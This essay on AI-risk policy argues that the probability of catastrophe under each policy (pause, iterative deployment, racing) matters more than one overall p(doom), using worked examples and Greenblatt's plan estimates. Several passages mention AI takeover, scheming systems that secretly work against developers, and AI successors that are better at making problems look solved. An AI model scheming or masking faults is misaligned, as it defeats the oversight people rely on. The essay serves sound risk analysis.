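# Risk under each policy, and why it matters more than a single probability of AI catastrophe

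## How a choice of policy depends on the risk under each option

Some AI researchers think that future AI systems could kill everyone or take permanent control of the world, while others think the danger is close to nil. People who debate the matter often state their view as a single probability of disaster, called "p(doom)" in slang. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, who considers it effectively zero.

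Governments and AI companies can stop building stronger AI systems for a while, keep releasing them and fix what goes wrong, or hurry to stay ahead of rivals. The choice depends on how probable catastrophe would be under each option, which a single overall probability does not include. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reprints a thread in which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that "you want action-conditional doom". Two people who both put the overall probability at 20 percent can favor opposite policies, and people can favor the same policy even if one says 5 percent and the other says 80.

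### The terms

Catastrophe here means human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control to AI. The definition must name both outcomes because people use "doom" for either. A comment under *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay against the term, illustrates the confusion with an invented conversation. Alice puts the probability of doom at 90 percent, meaning that AI will disempower humanity without necessarily killing anyone. Bob puts it at 5 percent, meaning extinction only, and concludes that building AI is worth the risk. He thinks disempowerment is 95 percent likely and accepts it in order to build AI, but Alice comes away believing that he thinks it unlikely.

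Published estimates are just as sensitive to the wording. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, notes in its list of people's p(doom) values that the domain experts in one study gave 3 percent for existential risk from AI and 12 percent for an AI catastrophe, a looser category than the one defined above. An expert who gives 3 percent for the first and another who gives 12 percent for the second may not disagree.

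A person's baseline probability is their overall probability of catastrophe, averaged over the policies they expect the world to follow. Most people who use p(doom) in an exact sense seem to mean this. A conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe if the world follows a particular policy. The risk difference between two policies is the conditional risk of one minus that of the other, in percentage points. If a person puts the risk at 5 percent under a pause and 20 percent without one, the difference is 15 points in the pause's favour. This difference is a reason to pause only to the extent that pausing would cause it. Some of it may exist because a world willing to pause would be more careful anyway.

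Three policies are enough for most purposes. A pause means that one developer, one country or several stop developing more capable frontier systems (the most advanced AI models of their day). Iterative deployment means releasing successively stronger systems and correcting faults as they appear. Racing means developing as fast as possible to stay ahead of rivals.

These labels are coarse, especially "a pause". When Yudkowsky proposed that people name the minimum policy that would prevent extinction, one commenter under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* asked whether he meant a policy set by treaty, one set by American regulators, or one somehow adopted by the top twenty people at the top twenty laboratories. A halt by one careful company carries a different risk from a halt under a treaty that its rivals obey. A person could reasonably consider the treaty less risky than iterative deployment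 and the lone company's halt riskier. For simplicity, the examples below treat "a pause" as one option with one risk.

### The baseline as a weighted average

Suppose the world will follow exactly one of the three policies over the period in question. Then the ordinary rules of probability give the baseline as a sum with one term for each policy:

baseline = (probability of a pause × risk under a pause) + (probability of iterative deployment × risk under iterative deployment) + (probability of a race × risk under a race)

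The "exactly one" condition allows for sequences of policies. Someone who expects three years of racing and then a pause can count that sequence as a separate policy with its own term.

Ada, an invented person, thinks a pause is 10 percent likely, iterative deployment 60 percent and a race 30 percent. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent under a pause, 20 percent under iterative deployment and 25 percent under a race. Her baseline is 0.10 × 5 + 0.60 × 20 + 0.30 × 25 = 0.5 + 12 + 7.5 = 20 percent.

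Ada's baseline of 20 percent combines two kinds of belief. Her conditional risks are beliefs about how dangerous the technology is when people handle it in a given way, and her weights are a political forecast. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* makes much the same distinction between how hard superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is to navigate and how competently humanity will navigate it. Either kind of belief can change without the other. If Ada became convinced that governments were about to agree on a halt, and changed her weights to 70, 20 and 10, her baseline would drop to 10 percent. If she decided instead that a race was nearly certain, and changed them to 10, 10 and 80, it would rise to 22.5 percent. In both cases she would still think a pause was the safest option, with a risk 15 points lower than that of iterative deployment.

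Whoever makes the decision can ignore the weights. A government that could bring about a pause by itself doesn't need the probability that a pause will happen; it needs to compare 5 with 20 and 25. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) complained of hearing people at AI companies use "probability of doom" fatalistically, as though it didn't depend partly on their own choices.

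Most people have only a little influence on which policy is chosen. Suppose a campaign raises the probability of a pause by 5 percentage points and lowers the probability of a race by the same amount. The baseline then changes by 0.05 times the difference between the two conditional risks, regardless of how high it was before. For Ada, the change is 0.05 × (5 − 25), a fall of one percentage point.

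Conditional risks are averages over unknown facts. One commenter under the same post wrote that the numbers he finds valuable are probabilities of a bad outcome given both the hidden facts about misalignment (whether AI systems end up with aims their makers did not intend) and the strategy people use against it. Ada's 20 percent under iterative deployment might come from an even chance of an easy world, where the risk is 2 percent, and a hard one, where it is 38 percent. Her 5 percent under a pause might be the average of 0 percent in the easy world and 10 percent in the hard one. A pause would then reduce the risk by 2 percentage points in the easy world and 28 in the hard one, so almost all the benefit she expects from it depends on the world being hard, which she is unsure of. If she must choose before she finds out, the averages, 20 and 5 percent, are still the right numbers to use.

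### Equal baselines and opposite choices

Ben and Clara are also hypothetical. They share Ada's forecast of what the world will do (10, 60 and 30 percent) and disagree with her only about how dangerous each policy is.

| | Risk under a pause | Risk under iterative deployment | Risk under a race | Baseline | Safest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5% | 20% | 25% | 20% | Pause |
| Ben | 35% | 20% | 15% | 20% | Race |
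| Clara | 26% | 15% | 28% | 20% | Iterative deployment |

Ben's sum is 3.5 + 12 + 4.5 and Clara's is 2.6 + 9 + 8.4. All three people would therefore give 20 percent as their p(doom), but on risk alone each would vote for a different policy.

None of the three rows is absurd. Ada might believe that safety research is the bottleneck and mainly needs time. Ben might believe that the developers who obey a pause are the careful ones, so a pause gives the lead to people who will take fewer precautions. He therefore fears a pause most and wants the present leaders as far ahead as possible. Clara might think that developers learn what is wrong with a system mainly by putting it into use, so a pause stops the learning and a race leaves no time to apply it. The numbers were chosen to make the sums come out at exactly 20 and are not estimates. They show only that a baseline of 20 percent is compatible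 with any of the three choices.

Asking people for the risk on the path the world is most likely to take, instead of the overall risk, would separate Clara from the others but would still miss the disagreement between Ada and Ben. Both put the risk under iterative deployment at 20 percent, and they disagree only about the two policies they consider less likely.

Because of these weights, a baseline can be especially uninformative about the risk under a pause. If a person gives a pause a 10 percent chance, raising their estimate of the risk under a pause from 0 to 100 percent raises their baseline by only 10 points, and small adjustments to the other two risks can cancel that. The less likely someone thinks a policy is, the less their estimate of its risk affects their baseline. Advocates of a pause usually believe that the world is not about to adopt one, so their estimate of the risk under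 a pause has the least effect on their p(doom), even though it matters most to their case.

The baseline tightly limits the possible risk under each policy only when it is near 0 or 100 percent, and even then the limits depend on the weights. Someone with a baseline of 99 percent who gave a pause a 10 percent chance would have to put the risk under a pause at 90 percent or more, since the other two policies can contribute at most 90 points to the baseline. If they gave a pause only a 1 percent chance, they could think it carried no risk. A baseline of exactly zero means zero risk under every policy that has any chance of happening, so the choice among those policies has to rest on something other than catastrophe.

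### Unequal baselines and the same choice

Two more invented people, Dora and Emil, use the same weights of 10, 60 and 30 percent. Dora puts the risks under a pause, iterative deployment and a race at 1, 5 and 6 percent, so her baseline is 0.1 + 3 + 1.8, or 4.9 percent. Emil puts them at 50, 80 and 90 percent, so his baseline is 5 + 48 + 27, or 80 percent.

Dora and Emil would disagree in most arguments about AI, but both prefer a pause, and they rank the policies in the same order. Only that order matters to the choice as long as the policies' other drawbacks are equal. Emil expects a pause to reduce the risk by 30 percentage points, while Dora expects a reduction of 4, but Emil also expects a pause to fail half the time.

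### Adding the cost of a policy

Policies have different downsides. A pause delays any benefits of AI, such as advances in medicine, so some people who would have lived to see them will not. Anyone choosing a policy has to weigh the reduction in risk against such losses.

The simplest way is to set the value of catastrophe at 0 and the value of survival under iterative deployment at 1. Let survival after a pause be worth a share c less, that is, 1 − c. If c is 0.1, a world that paused and came through is worth 90 percent of a world that came through without pausing. The expected value of a policy is then the probability of survival times the value of surviving that way:

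- iterative deployment: (1 − risk under iteration) × 1
- a pause: (1 − risk under a pause) × (1 − c)

A pause wins if the second quantity is larger than the first. Solving for c gives the condition

c < (risk under iteration − risk under a pause) ÷ (1 − risk under a pause)

with the risks written as fractions. The top of the expression is the risk difference. The bottom is the probability of surviving a pause, and it is there because the cost of a pause falls only on a world that survives to bear it. In a world that ends in catastrophe, the lost years of better medicine make no difference to a value already at 0.

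Dora will give up at most (0.05 − 0.01) ÷ 0.99, or about 4 percent, of the value of the future for a pause, and Emil will give up as much as (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 60 percent. If a pause would sacrifice 2 percent, both favor it. If it would sacrifice 10 percent, Emil still favors it (0.45 against 0.20), but Dora prefers to continue iterative deployment (0.95 against 0.891). If it would sacrifice more than 60 percent, both oppose it. Whether the gap between 4.9 and 80 percent matters for policy therefore depends on how much value the particular pause would sacrifice. A short pause that only delays most of the benefits may sacrifice so little that the gap does not matter.

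Under the rule, the risk difference is not quite enough to settle the choice once cost comes in. Dora would accept a cost of about 4 percent to bring the risk from 5 percent down to 1. A person who thought a pause would bring it from 84 percent down to 80, the same 4 points, would accept a cost of up to 0.04 ÷ 0.20, or 20 percent. The higher the risk that remains after the pause, the smaller the chance that anyone will be alive to bear the cost. So the level of risk also matters, but the relevant level is the one under the policies being compared, not the baseline.

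Suppose survival is worth 1 under iterative deployment and 1 + g after winning a race. For Ada, a race is then better than iterative deployment if 0.75 × (1 + g) exceeds 0.80, which happens when g is above about 7 percent. Somebody can therefore think racing is the most dangerous of the three policies and still favour it over iterative deployment, if they believe that who wins matters enough.

People can disagree about what c should include. It can cover more than delayed benefits, because AI may also protect people from other dangers. A commenter under *Stop talking about p(doom)* offered toy numbers in which AI has a 5 percent chance of directly causing an avoidable doom and a 15 percent chance of averting one that people or nature would otherwise cause. Anyone who believed something like that would have to include the protection lost during a long pause in c, which could then be large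 even for someone who cared only about survival.

Assigning catastrophe a value of zero is also debatable. It treats extinction and loss of control as equally bad, and Bob, in the conversation above, clearly does not. If catastrophe instead has a value d between 0 and 1, the largest acceptable cost is multiplied by 1 − d. If Emil came to think a world under AI control was half as good as one under human control, and expected any catastrophe to be of that kind, his limit would fall from 60 percent to 30 percent even if his probabilities stayed the same.

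### Fixing the horizon

Every risk so far has been a probability of catastrophe by some unstated date. People also leave out the date in practice. PauseAI warns that the values on its list are hard to compare because the time horizon is often missing. The post *Levels of Doom* points out that "doom" leaves unclear both what the outcome is and when to judge it. *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists possible meanings of the term, including the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years and the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years.

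The omission is serious when comparing policies, because a pause may postpone risk instead of removing it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that building systems far more capable than people carries a 20 percent risk whenever people do it. Under iterative deployment they would do it in the next ten years, and the alternative is a ten-year pause. Over those ten years, the risk is 20 percent under iterative deployment and roughly zero under the pause. Twenty years later, after development has resumed and the systems have been built, the cumulative risk is 20 percent under both policies. The pause has given people ten more years before facing the risk, which is worth something to those who live in them, but it has not reduced the risk that humanity eventually faces.

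A pause lowers long-run risk only if something improves while it lasts. The natural candidate is safety research, so a key quantity is safety productivity, meaning how much a month of that research lowers the danger of later systems. If ten years of research cut the risk from later systems from 20 percent to 12, the pause would lower long-run risk by 8 percentage points. The benefit would be smaller if existing systems stayed in use and were themselves somewhat dangerous. At half a percent a year, they would carry a risk of about 5 percent over the decade, and the total risk under the pause would be a little over 16 percent. If the research cut the later risk only to 16 percent, the total would be just above 20 percent, and the pause would make matters very slightly worse.

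*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works out this balance in a formal model of a period of rapid AI progress. It uses cumulative hazard, the danger added up over time. On the standard definition, the chance of survival is e raised to minus that total. In the benchmark case, a month of pause at the start reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117, which multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.12. The reduction shrinks the later the pause starts, and from month 15.9 a month of pause adds more hazard than it removes. By then the current AI model is already dangerous to keep running, and little danger from further development remains for new knowledge to reduce.

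These figures depend on what developers do during the pause. If they move their research computing into safety work, they learn 2.16 times as fast, the first month saves 0.255, and pausing helps until month 16.7. If they put all the computing into running existing models, they learn at half the usual speed and pausing stops helping at month 14.8. These results come from one scenario with assumed parameters, so the exact months deserve little weight. The change from benefit to harm matters more, because it means that a pause starting now and one starting in sixteen months carry different risks. According to the paper, a later pause can also be worth more than an earlier one if stronger models make safety research more productive.

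The horizon therefore has to be the same for every policy and long enough to include what happens after a pause ends. Some common versions of p(doom) fail this test in a less obvious way. For example, *Stop talking about p(doom)* also lists the probability that we die shortly after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds), given that it arrives. That probability may be a good measure of how dangerous AGI would be, but it excludes every future in which nobody builds AGI, which is the outcome that supporters of a permanent halt want. A fixed date such as 2100 avoids this problem, but forecasters then have to predict what governments and developers will do for decades after a pause ends.

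## The dispute over asking people for their p(doom)

Yudkowsky says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up AGI arrival dates at parties, and that they then started trading p(doom) instead. In the thread reprinted in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he compares the number to an astrological sign and believes that using it this way socially makes it harder to think calmly about the underlying facts.

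Besides objecting that the probability of doom depends on what people do, he argues that people can give the same number and have very different models of what will happen, as Ada, Ben and Clara do. He adds that most people can't state such a number meaningfully because they have never trained in calibration, the skill of giving probabilities that match how often things happen. He avoids putting his own intuitions into numbers because he suspects that doing so distorts them.

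The worries about calibration and distortion also apply to conditional risks. Someone who can't give a trustworthy overall figure will hardly do better with separate figures for a pause and a race. Yudkowsky would rather people asked each other a question that doesn't involve probabilities: "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?"

Other people refuse to give a number. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, told an interviewer that he wasn't confident in his answer and that the custom of asking for off-the-cuff numbers implies they matter more than they do. The essay *Varieties of Doom* argues against giving a number because "doom" covers several morally distinct outcomes, so an interviewer can make a considered answer sound like a willingness to play Russian roulette with everyone on earth.

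One reader answered Yudkowsky's question with details that a p(doom) would leave out. The reader assumes that AGI is possible, that superintelligence would follow quickly, and that nobody can make superintelligence reliably safe. If AGI requires models several orders of magnitude larger than today's, the reader's minimum policy is a permanent global halt, which China and the United States would enforce by military treaty. If a training run costing under $50 million would be enough, the reader fears that no policy would work. Someone with these views might give a very high p(doom) in either case, even though a halt would prevent catastrophe in the first and might achieve nothing in the second.

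### Objections to the substitute question

1a3orn, the commenter who asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant, also asked why there should be a single sufficient policy. The most realistic plan might combine several measures, none of them enough alone, and 1a3orn worried that the question steers people towards dramatic single steps. Another reader replied that a combination of policies is itself a policy. That seems right, but the word "necessary" is still a problem. If a treaty and a breakthrough in safety research would each be sufficient to prevent extinction, neither is necessary, and the question has no answer unless "one or the other" counts as a policy. One reader proposed asking for a minimal sufficient policy instead.

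1a3orn's last complaint was that a person's answer, like their p(doom), follows from their model of how AI will develop. Trading answers might help people form coalitions, but it wouldn't explain why they disagree.

No policy prevents extinction with certainty. One commenter asked whether Yudkowsky wanted a policy that leaves a 50, 10, 1 or 0 percent chance of extinction, and thought that people in AI safety talk too much about eliminating risks and too little about reducing them. Another found this pedantic, since nobody told that a door needs a new hinge asks how likely the hinge is to fix it. A third replied that doors are far easier to predict than the future. The commenter added that in 1920 it would have been a mistake to ask for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France within fifty years, and more useful to ask which policies best supported peace, and how.

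Which policies count as sufficient depends on the threshold. Emil puts the risk at 80 percent under iterative deployment and 50 percent under a pause, so he would call a pause sufficient if the threshold were 50 percent. (One reader remembered Yudkowsky saying that he would accept any solution that good, but couldn't find the source.) If the threshold were 10 percent, Emil couldn't name a sufficient policy, while Dora, who puts the risk under iterative deployment at 5 percent, would call that policy sufficient. Readers also suggested thresholds in words, such as a risk no higher than that of nuclear war, or one low enough that AI is no longer civilization's top priority.

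Whatever the threshold, the answer to the question is the least demanding policy whose conditional risk falls below it. A person needs at least a rough idea of the conditional risks to answer, but the answer leaves out much of what they know. If Emil says "no policy is sufficient", his answer doesn't reveal that he expects a pause to cut the risk by 30 percentage points.

### Asking for the risk under a strategy or a route

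Some readers saw no need to give up probabilities. One commenter under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* called "What's your P(AI takeover)" a totally reasonable question and thought it would be crazy never to give a bottom-line estimate. But the commenter saw that estimate as a consequence of the variables that matter for decisions, and preferred the probabilities described earlier, which are conditional on both the facts about misalignment and the strategy.

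The commenter needs these to choose what to work on. The choice is often between preparing for "Plan A worlds", roughly those where governments and companies make a great effort against the danger, and "Plan D worlds", where few people do. It depends on how much a given piece of work would lower the probability of takeover in each. Another comment in the thread lists facts to hold fixed, such as whether AI systems turn out to be scheming (secretly working against their developers while appearing to cooperate) and whether a responsible company leads its rivals by three years.

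Asking separately how likely a threat is and how much a policy would help if it were real can reveal disagreement between people who expect the policy to reduce risk by the same amount. Suppose two people both expect a pause to reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, and both think it helps only if AI systems scheme. One thinks scheming is 50 percent likely and that a pause would then reduce the risk by 20 points. The other thinks scheming is 20 percent likely and that a pause would then reduce the risk by 50 points. If an experiment convinced both that scheming was certain, the first would expect a pause to reduce the risk by 20 points and the second by 50.

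Katja Grace, who studies expert opinion on AI, proposes a similar formula for a different reason. In *Doom as a bad method, not a utopia trade-off*, she objects that talk of p(doom) makes it sound as though AI itself carried a particular chance of doom. She would ask for the probability of doom given a route to advanced AI, such as scaling up large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. She thinks most people mean the probability on the current trajectory, but leave it unclear whether that trajectory includes their own actions.

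One of her readers disagreed with the essay. If superintelligence had a 50 percent chance of destroying everything and a 50 percent chance of creating utopia, he would favor building it without much further thought. He objects only because he thinks destruction is almost certain. But whether a 50 percent risk is worth taking depends on the alternatives. If a slower route led to the same utopia with a 10 percent risk, the first route would be a poor choice even for someone happy to gamble. Another reader doubted that any such route exists, because he or she expects attempts at a pause to raise the chance that a less responsible organization builds superintelligence first. This reader thinks that unusually thoughtful policies might halve the risk.

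A reader who agreed with Grace thought "advanced AI from scaling up LLMs" was still too vague, because a useful condition has to specify the route in a lot of detail. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* runs into the same difficulty when it recommends separating the risk of building superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, from the risk all things considered. A commenter objected that developers will use whatever techniques exist at the time, so the first number could greatly overstate the danger. People would also quote it as though it were a forecast.

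Detailed questions are harder to ask because a respondent must give many estimates to cover the options. Rob Bensinger, who has tried several alternatives to p(doom), sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk in 2021. One asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. That is closer than p(doom) to what a funder of such research wants to know, since it counts only losses that more research would have prevented. In 2023 Bensinger produced a chart with many more questions, which is too complex, according to the post, for anything but an occasional high-effort survey.

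### What the baseline is good for

The baseline does limit how much any policy can achieve. If the world adopts one particular policy instead of the mixture of policies a person expects, the risk falls by the baseline minus that policy's conditional risk. A conditional risk can't be below zero, so the reduction can't be larger than the baseline. Someone who puts the baseline at 1 percent can conclude, without estimating anything else, that no policy would lower the risk from that baseline by more than 1 percentage point.

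The limit applies only to gains. Suppose a person thinks there is a 1 percent chance of a race, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 40 percent under a race and 0.6 percent under every other policy. The baseline is about 1 percent, but by these estimates a government that decided to race would raise the risk by nearly 40 percentage points.

Knowing the most that can be gained also helps people rank AI against other problems. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who had become fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. People kept telling him to keep working on it for the sake of the remaining 1 percent. The essay agrees that 1 percent of something huge is huge, but says people should notice when their top priority becomes "arguably 100x less important".

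The factor of 100 holds if work on the problem removes the same share of a 99 percent risk as of a 1 percent risk. A research program that removes a tenth of the risk lowers it by almost 10 percentage points in the first case and by a tenth of a point in the second. But some people put the risk at 99 percent because they think research hardly helps. They may expect a smaller reduction from the program than someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks research could halve it.

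Even people who care only about changes in risk need to know its level. A critic called Orthonormal blamed the fashion for p(doom) on Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Death with Dignity*, which measured success in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of survival divided by the chance of doom). Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about fighting for changes in log-odds and never tried to give an absolute number. But the same change in log-odds can change the chance of survival by different amounts, depending on the starting level. Doubling the odds of survival raises the chance from 1 percent to about 2, a gain of 1 point, or from 50 percent to 67, a gain of 17. Anyone who wants to know the gain in percentage points needs a starting level. Strictly, this is the risk under the policy the world would otherwise follow, but the baseline can be used instead when one policy is very likely.

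People also defend p(doom) as a summary of someone's view of the world. One commenter thought it plainly important to know whether a person expects AI to kill everyone within a few decades, though he would ask in those words and accept "probably not" or "it depends" as an answer. The post argues for a range of percentages, because people mean different things by "probably". Another commenter values numbers because people can check whether they are consistent. If someone gives a baseline of 20 percent, but their weights and conditional risks add up to 35 percent, they have found a mistake in their own thinking.

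A skeptic in the thread compared a person's p(doom) to an average. Two people at a party may both report an average of seven and conclude that they agree, even if the numbers behind their averages are completely different. Before they spoke, they at least knew they were ignorant of each other's numbers. The comparison fits a baseline, which is literally an average, and asking for the numbers that went into it solves the problem.

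### Whether 1 percent and 99 percent call for different policies

In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter couldn't see how disagreement about p(doom) leads to different policies. The commenter argued that people should postpone superintelligence whether its chance of killing us is 99 percent or 1 percent, because it is the greatest existential risk in the first case and arguably still the greatest in the second. The delay would make almost no difference to a very long future, since the region of space that humanity had settled at any given time would be only a few hundred light years narrower.

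The commenter argued that anyone who favors building superintelligence at once must either not care about the far future or have a much lower p(doom). The commenter's example was a p(doom) of 10⁻²⁰, all of it from the possibility that God, or whoever is simulating our universe, will destroy the universe once humans build superintelligence. In that case, a few centuries of theological research would be unlikely to change that risk, so people might as well build superintelligence now.

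The case against waiting for research doesn't require the probability of catastrophe to be so tiny. If the risk is 50 percent and research can't change it, a pause only postpones it, as in the earlier example of a ten-year pause. There is a better reason to pause for research if the risk is 1 percent and ten years of research could remove it.

A second commenter replied that the two numbers lead to very different policies if people care only about a limited stretch of the future. At 1 percent, the commenter argued, governments should regulate against the worst outcomes, but a broad pause could do more harm than good. At 99 percent, stopping AI would be worthwhile even at the risk of billions of deaths.

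The rule for weighing what a pause would give up supports the second commenter. It says that lowering the risk from 1 percent to 0 justifies giving up at most 1 percent of the future's value, while lowering it from 99 percent to 98 justifies giving up as much as half. The first commenter can accept this arithmetic and still recommend a delay in both cases, because someone who counts millions of years to come will think a delay loses far less than 1 percent of that value. They mostly disagree about how much a delay would lose. Another forum user took the long view further and said people should be yelling about a risk of 0.01 percent. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, or ten thousand lifetimes, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction means as many lives lost on average as the certain death of almost everyone now alive.

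A third participant thought the important thing was that research during a pause would both clarify the probability of catastrophe and lower it. The second commenter answered that one could say the same of research made possible by not pausing. They disagree about how productive safety research would be with or without a pause, and two people can disagree about that even if they both put p(doom) at 1 percent, or both at 99.

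The post's author rejected the idea of a single yes-or-no choice. There are countless possible laws, as well as decisions about careers, donations and what research to publish, and it would be extraordinary if a person at 1 percent and a person at 99 percent agreed about all of them. The author added that in practice the two groups clearly disagree about policy. That is a reason to expect p(doom) to predict which policies people support, but it doesn't show that they support those policies because of their p(doom). Someone who thinks alignment is very hard may give a high number and also believe that safety research needs more time, but only the need for more time is an argument for a pause.

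People's views on policy may also influence their p(doom). *Cutting AI Safety Down to Size* speculates that some people arrive at estimates above 90 percent partly because they feel that only a uniquely dangerous technology could justify telling others not to build it. The essay holds that society can forbid things that are merely dangerous or disruptive enough. On that view, harms short of extinction also count in favor of stopping, and the case for stopping doesn't require an extreme p(doom).

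### One person's chance of making a difference

Critics sometimes dismiss work on AI safety as a Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger promises an astronomically large reward in return for your wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but if the reward is large enough, paying has a higher expected value than refusing. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour describes a mugger who exploits research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential in the same way. Defenders of AI safety often reply that their work can't be a mugging, because p(doom) is high.

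The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) rejects this reply with a story in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet, and points out that the probability of hell is 50 percent. That high probability doesn't make the offer any better, because the probability that paying changes the outcome is still tiny.

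For someone who works on AI policy, that probability is how much their work lowers the risk, like the campaign's effect on Ada's baseline. Thornley thinks it is high enough for ordinary people to act on. He argues that the outcome is still open and that his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak support, because reaching a decision maker is much easier than changing the decision, and his only estimate is that the chance is far better than "1 in a bajillion".

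A reader made a stronger argument based on many small contributions. Suppose 10,000 people together reduce the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point. The average contribution is then a one-in-a-million chance of saving all 8 billion people alive, or 8,000 lives in expectation. If all 10,000 refused because their own chance was so small, the whole reduction would be lost. However, the next person to join could add much less than this average.

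Another reader pointed out that the high-p(doom) reply is often about what society or the American government should do. In that case, it assumes that the government can probably avert the risk if it is high. The participants in the exchange under the essay ended up agreeing that this assumption is safe for governments but far too doubtful for individuals. Even for governments, it is a claim about conditional risks that some people deny, including the reader who fears that no policy could stop AGI if it turned out to be cheap.

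A commenter on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum post noted that safety work might make catastrophe more likely, whereas the mugger either helps or does nothing. Most people in the field believe that some respected projects increase the risk, and they disagree about which. A person choosing a career therefore has to subtract the chance of causing a catastrophe from the chance of averting one, and the result can be negative even if p(doom) is very high.

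A very small chance of making a difference can still be worth acting on. *Most\* small probabilities aren’t pascalian* uses the example of aviation, where engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. A pilot who skipped a briefing or a training session would probably come to no harm, yet people admire pilots who prepare carefully for emergencies they are unlikely to see. The preparation takes little time and reduces the risk. Paying the stranger in the alley almost certainly doesn't reduce the risk of hell, even though that risk is 50 percent.

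## Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of risk under different plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has twice published estimates of the risk under several policies. The first set came out of a dispute in 2023. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) wrote that all progress toward AGI should already have stopped, and that "If we don't, there's more than a 10% chance we all die." They claimed that many people in AI safety believe this but don't say so publicly.

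Greenblatt replied in a comment that many of the people being criticized don't believe this, because they think policies other than a pause could bring the risk below 10 percent. He also gave his own estimates, which he called "not well considered".

| If this happens | Probability of doom |
|---|---|
| No condition (his baseline) | 35% |
| An executive order pauses scaling in 2024 | 25% |
| A law passed in 2024 creates a good regulatory agency | 5% |
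| Strong international coordination pauses all AI progress for ten years or more | 3% |

Scaling means training models with more and more computing power. The agency would require safety arguments and something like a responsible scaling policy, in which a company states what safeguards it must have before its models reach a given level of ability. The international pause would begin with computer hardware, including the manufacture of existing chips. None of the three happened, and the 2024 dates have passed, so the list now only records what Greenblatt thought in 2023.

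The list contains two policies that people would call a pause, and their risk estimates differ by 22 percentage points. In another comment, Greenblatt explained that many people doubt the value of pausing scaling alone because of "overhang". Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so developers could jump ahead as soon as it ended. He thought a sufficient pause would mean asking Nvidia and TSMC, which design and make the chips, to mostly shut down, and that this would be extremely difficult to achieve. He wrote that if he were running the United States, he would slow scaling considerably, but without strong international coordination he would care mostly about safety standards.

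In Greenblatt's estimates, the agency is almost as safe as the ten-year pause, with a 5 percent risk compared to 3 percent. By the rule for weighing a policy's downsides, that difference justifies giving up only about 2 percent of the future's value (0.02 ÷ 0.97). Someone who accepts these estimates and thinks a ten-year pause would lose more than that should prefer the agency.

The case for the agency therefore depends heavily on the 5 percent estimate. Greenblatt said the agency would lower the risk partly by stopping development if that appeared necessary. Joe Collman, another commenter, asked why anyone should expect such rules to trigger a stop. He argued that unless every developer has agreed to objective tests, a company can always say that the danger is fairly high but that pausing alone won't help. He also thought it possible that everyone would die before the need to stop was clear.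 Collman could have agreed with Greenblatt's 35 percent and still rejected the agency if he put the risk under it at 25 percent instead of 5.

### Plans A to E

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), Greenblatt replaced the list of laws with five plans, ordered by how much political will each requires. The plans also differ in lead time, which is how long developers can spend on safety before someone less careful overtakes them.

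| Plan | Who is willing to act | Lead time | How they use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and let AI become more capable slowly, under control |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Concentrate on safety work while the lead lasts |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Spend the lead on misalignment, then hand over quickly to AI systems, perhaps in a "janky" way |
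| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly indifferent | Shorter still | Get what safety research they can from limited computing power and prepare a handover that is plausibly safe |
| E | Almost nobody | Shortest | Try to create political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, with the other plans in between. Takeover is narrower than catastrophe as defined earlier because it excludes human extinction caused by people misusing AI. The figures therefore aren't exactly comparable to his 2023 estimates of "doom".

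The handover in Plans C and D is when people let AI systems run AI research, including research on making their successors safe. In the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt described how this could go. If the first systems in charge are honest and careful, they may make the next generation safer, which in turn makes the one after it safer. If they are careless, they may build successors that behave worse and are better at making problems look solved. Even honest systems might report that they can't make their successors safe in the time available. People would then need a way to slow development after the handover as well as before it.

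Lead time matters so much because Greenblatt expects very fast progress once AI systems match the best human AI researchers. His median guess is that the field will then make four or five years of progress in a single year. A company with a six-month lead would be two years or more ahead of its rivals, measured by the current pace. It could spend those six months on safety without falling behind. But if it kept developing at full speed, it would have to deal with two years' worth of new abilities, and any dangers they brought, in the same six months.

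He also told the podcast that it is easy to imagine a situation that is "totally manageable but brutally mismanaged in practice". Developers might avoid takeover through fairly ordinary work. They would spend time on each fault, check that they had removed it and let outsiders check too. This would be expensive and slow, and a company or country in a race might not do it. In one of his scenarios, the United States and China both know they have only hidden a serious fault, and both carry on because they are afraid of losing. If he is right, much of the gap between 7 and 75 percent comes from how much effort people make, and the technology could be equally difficult to make safe under every plan.

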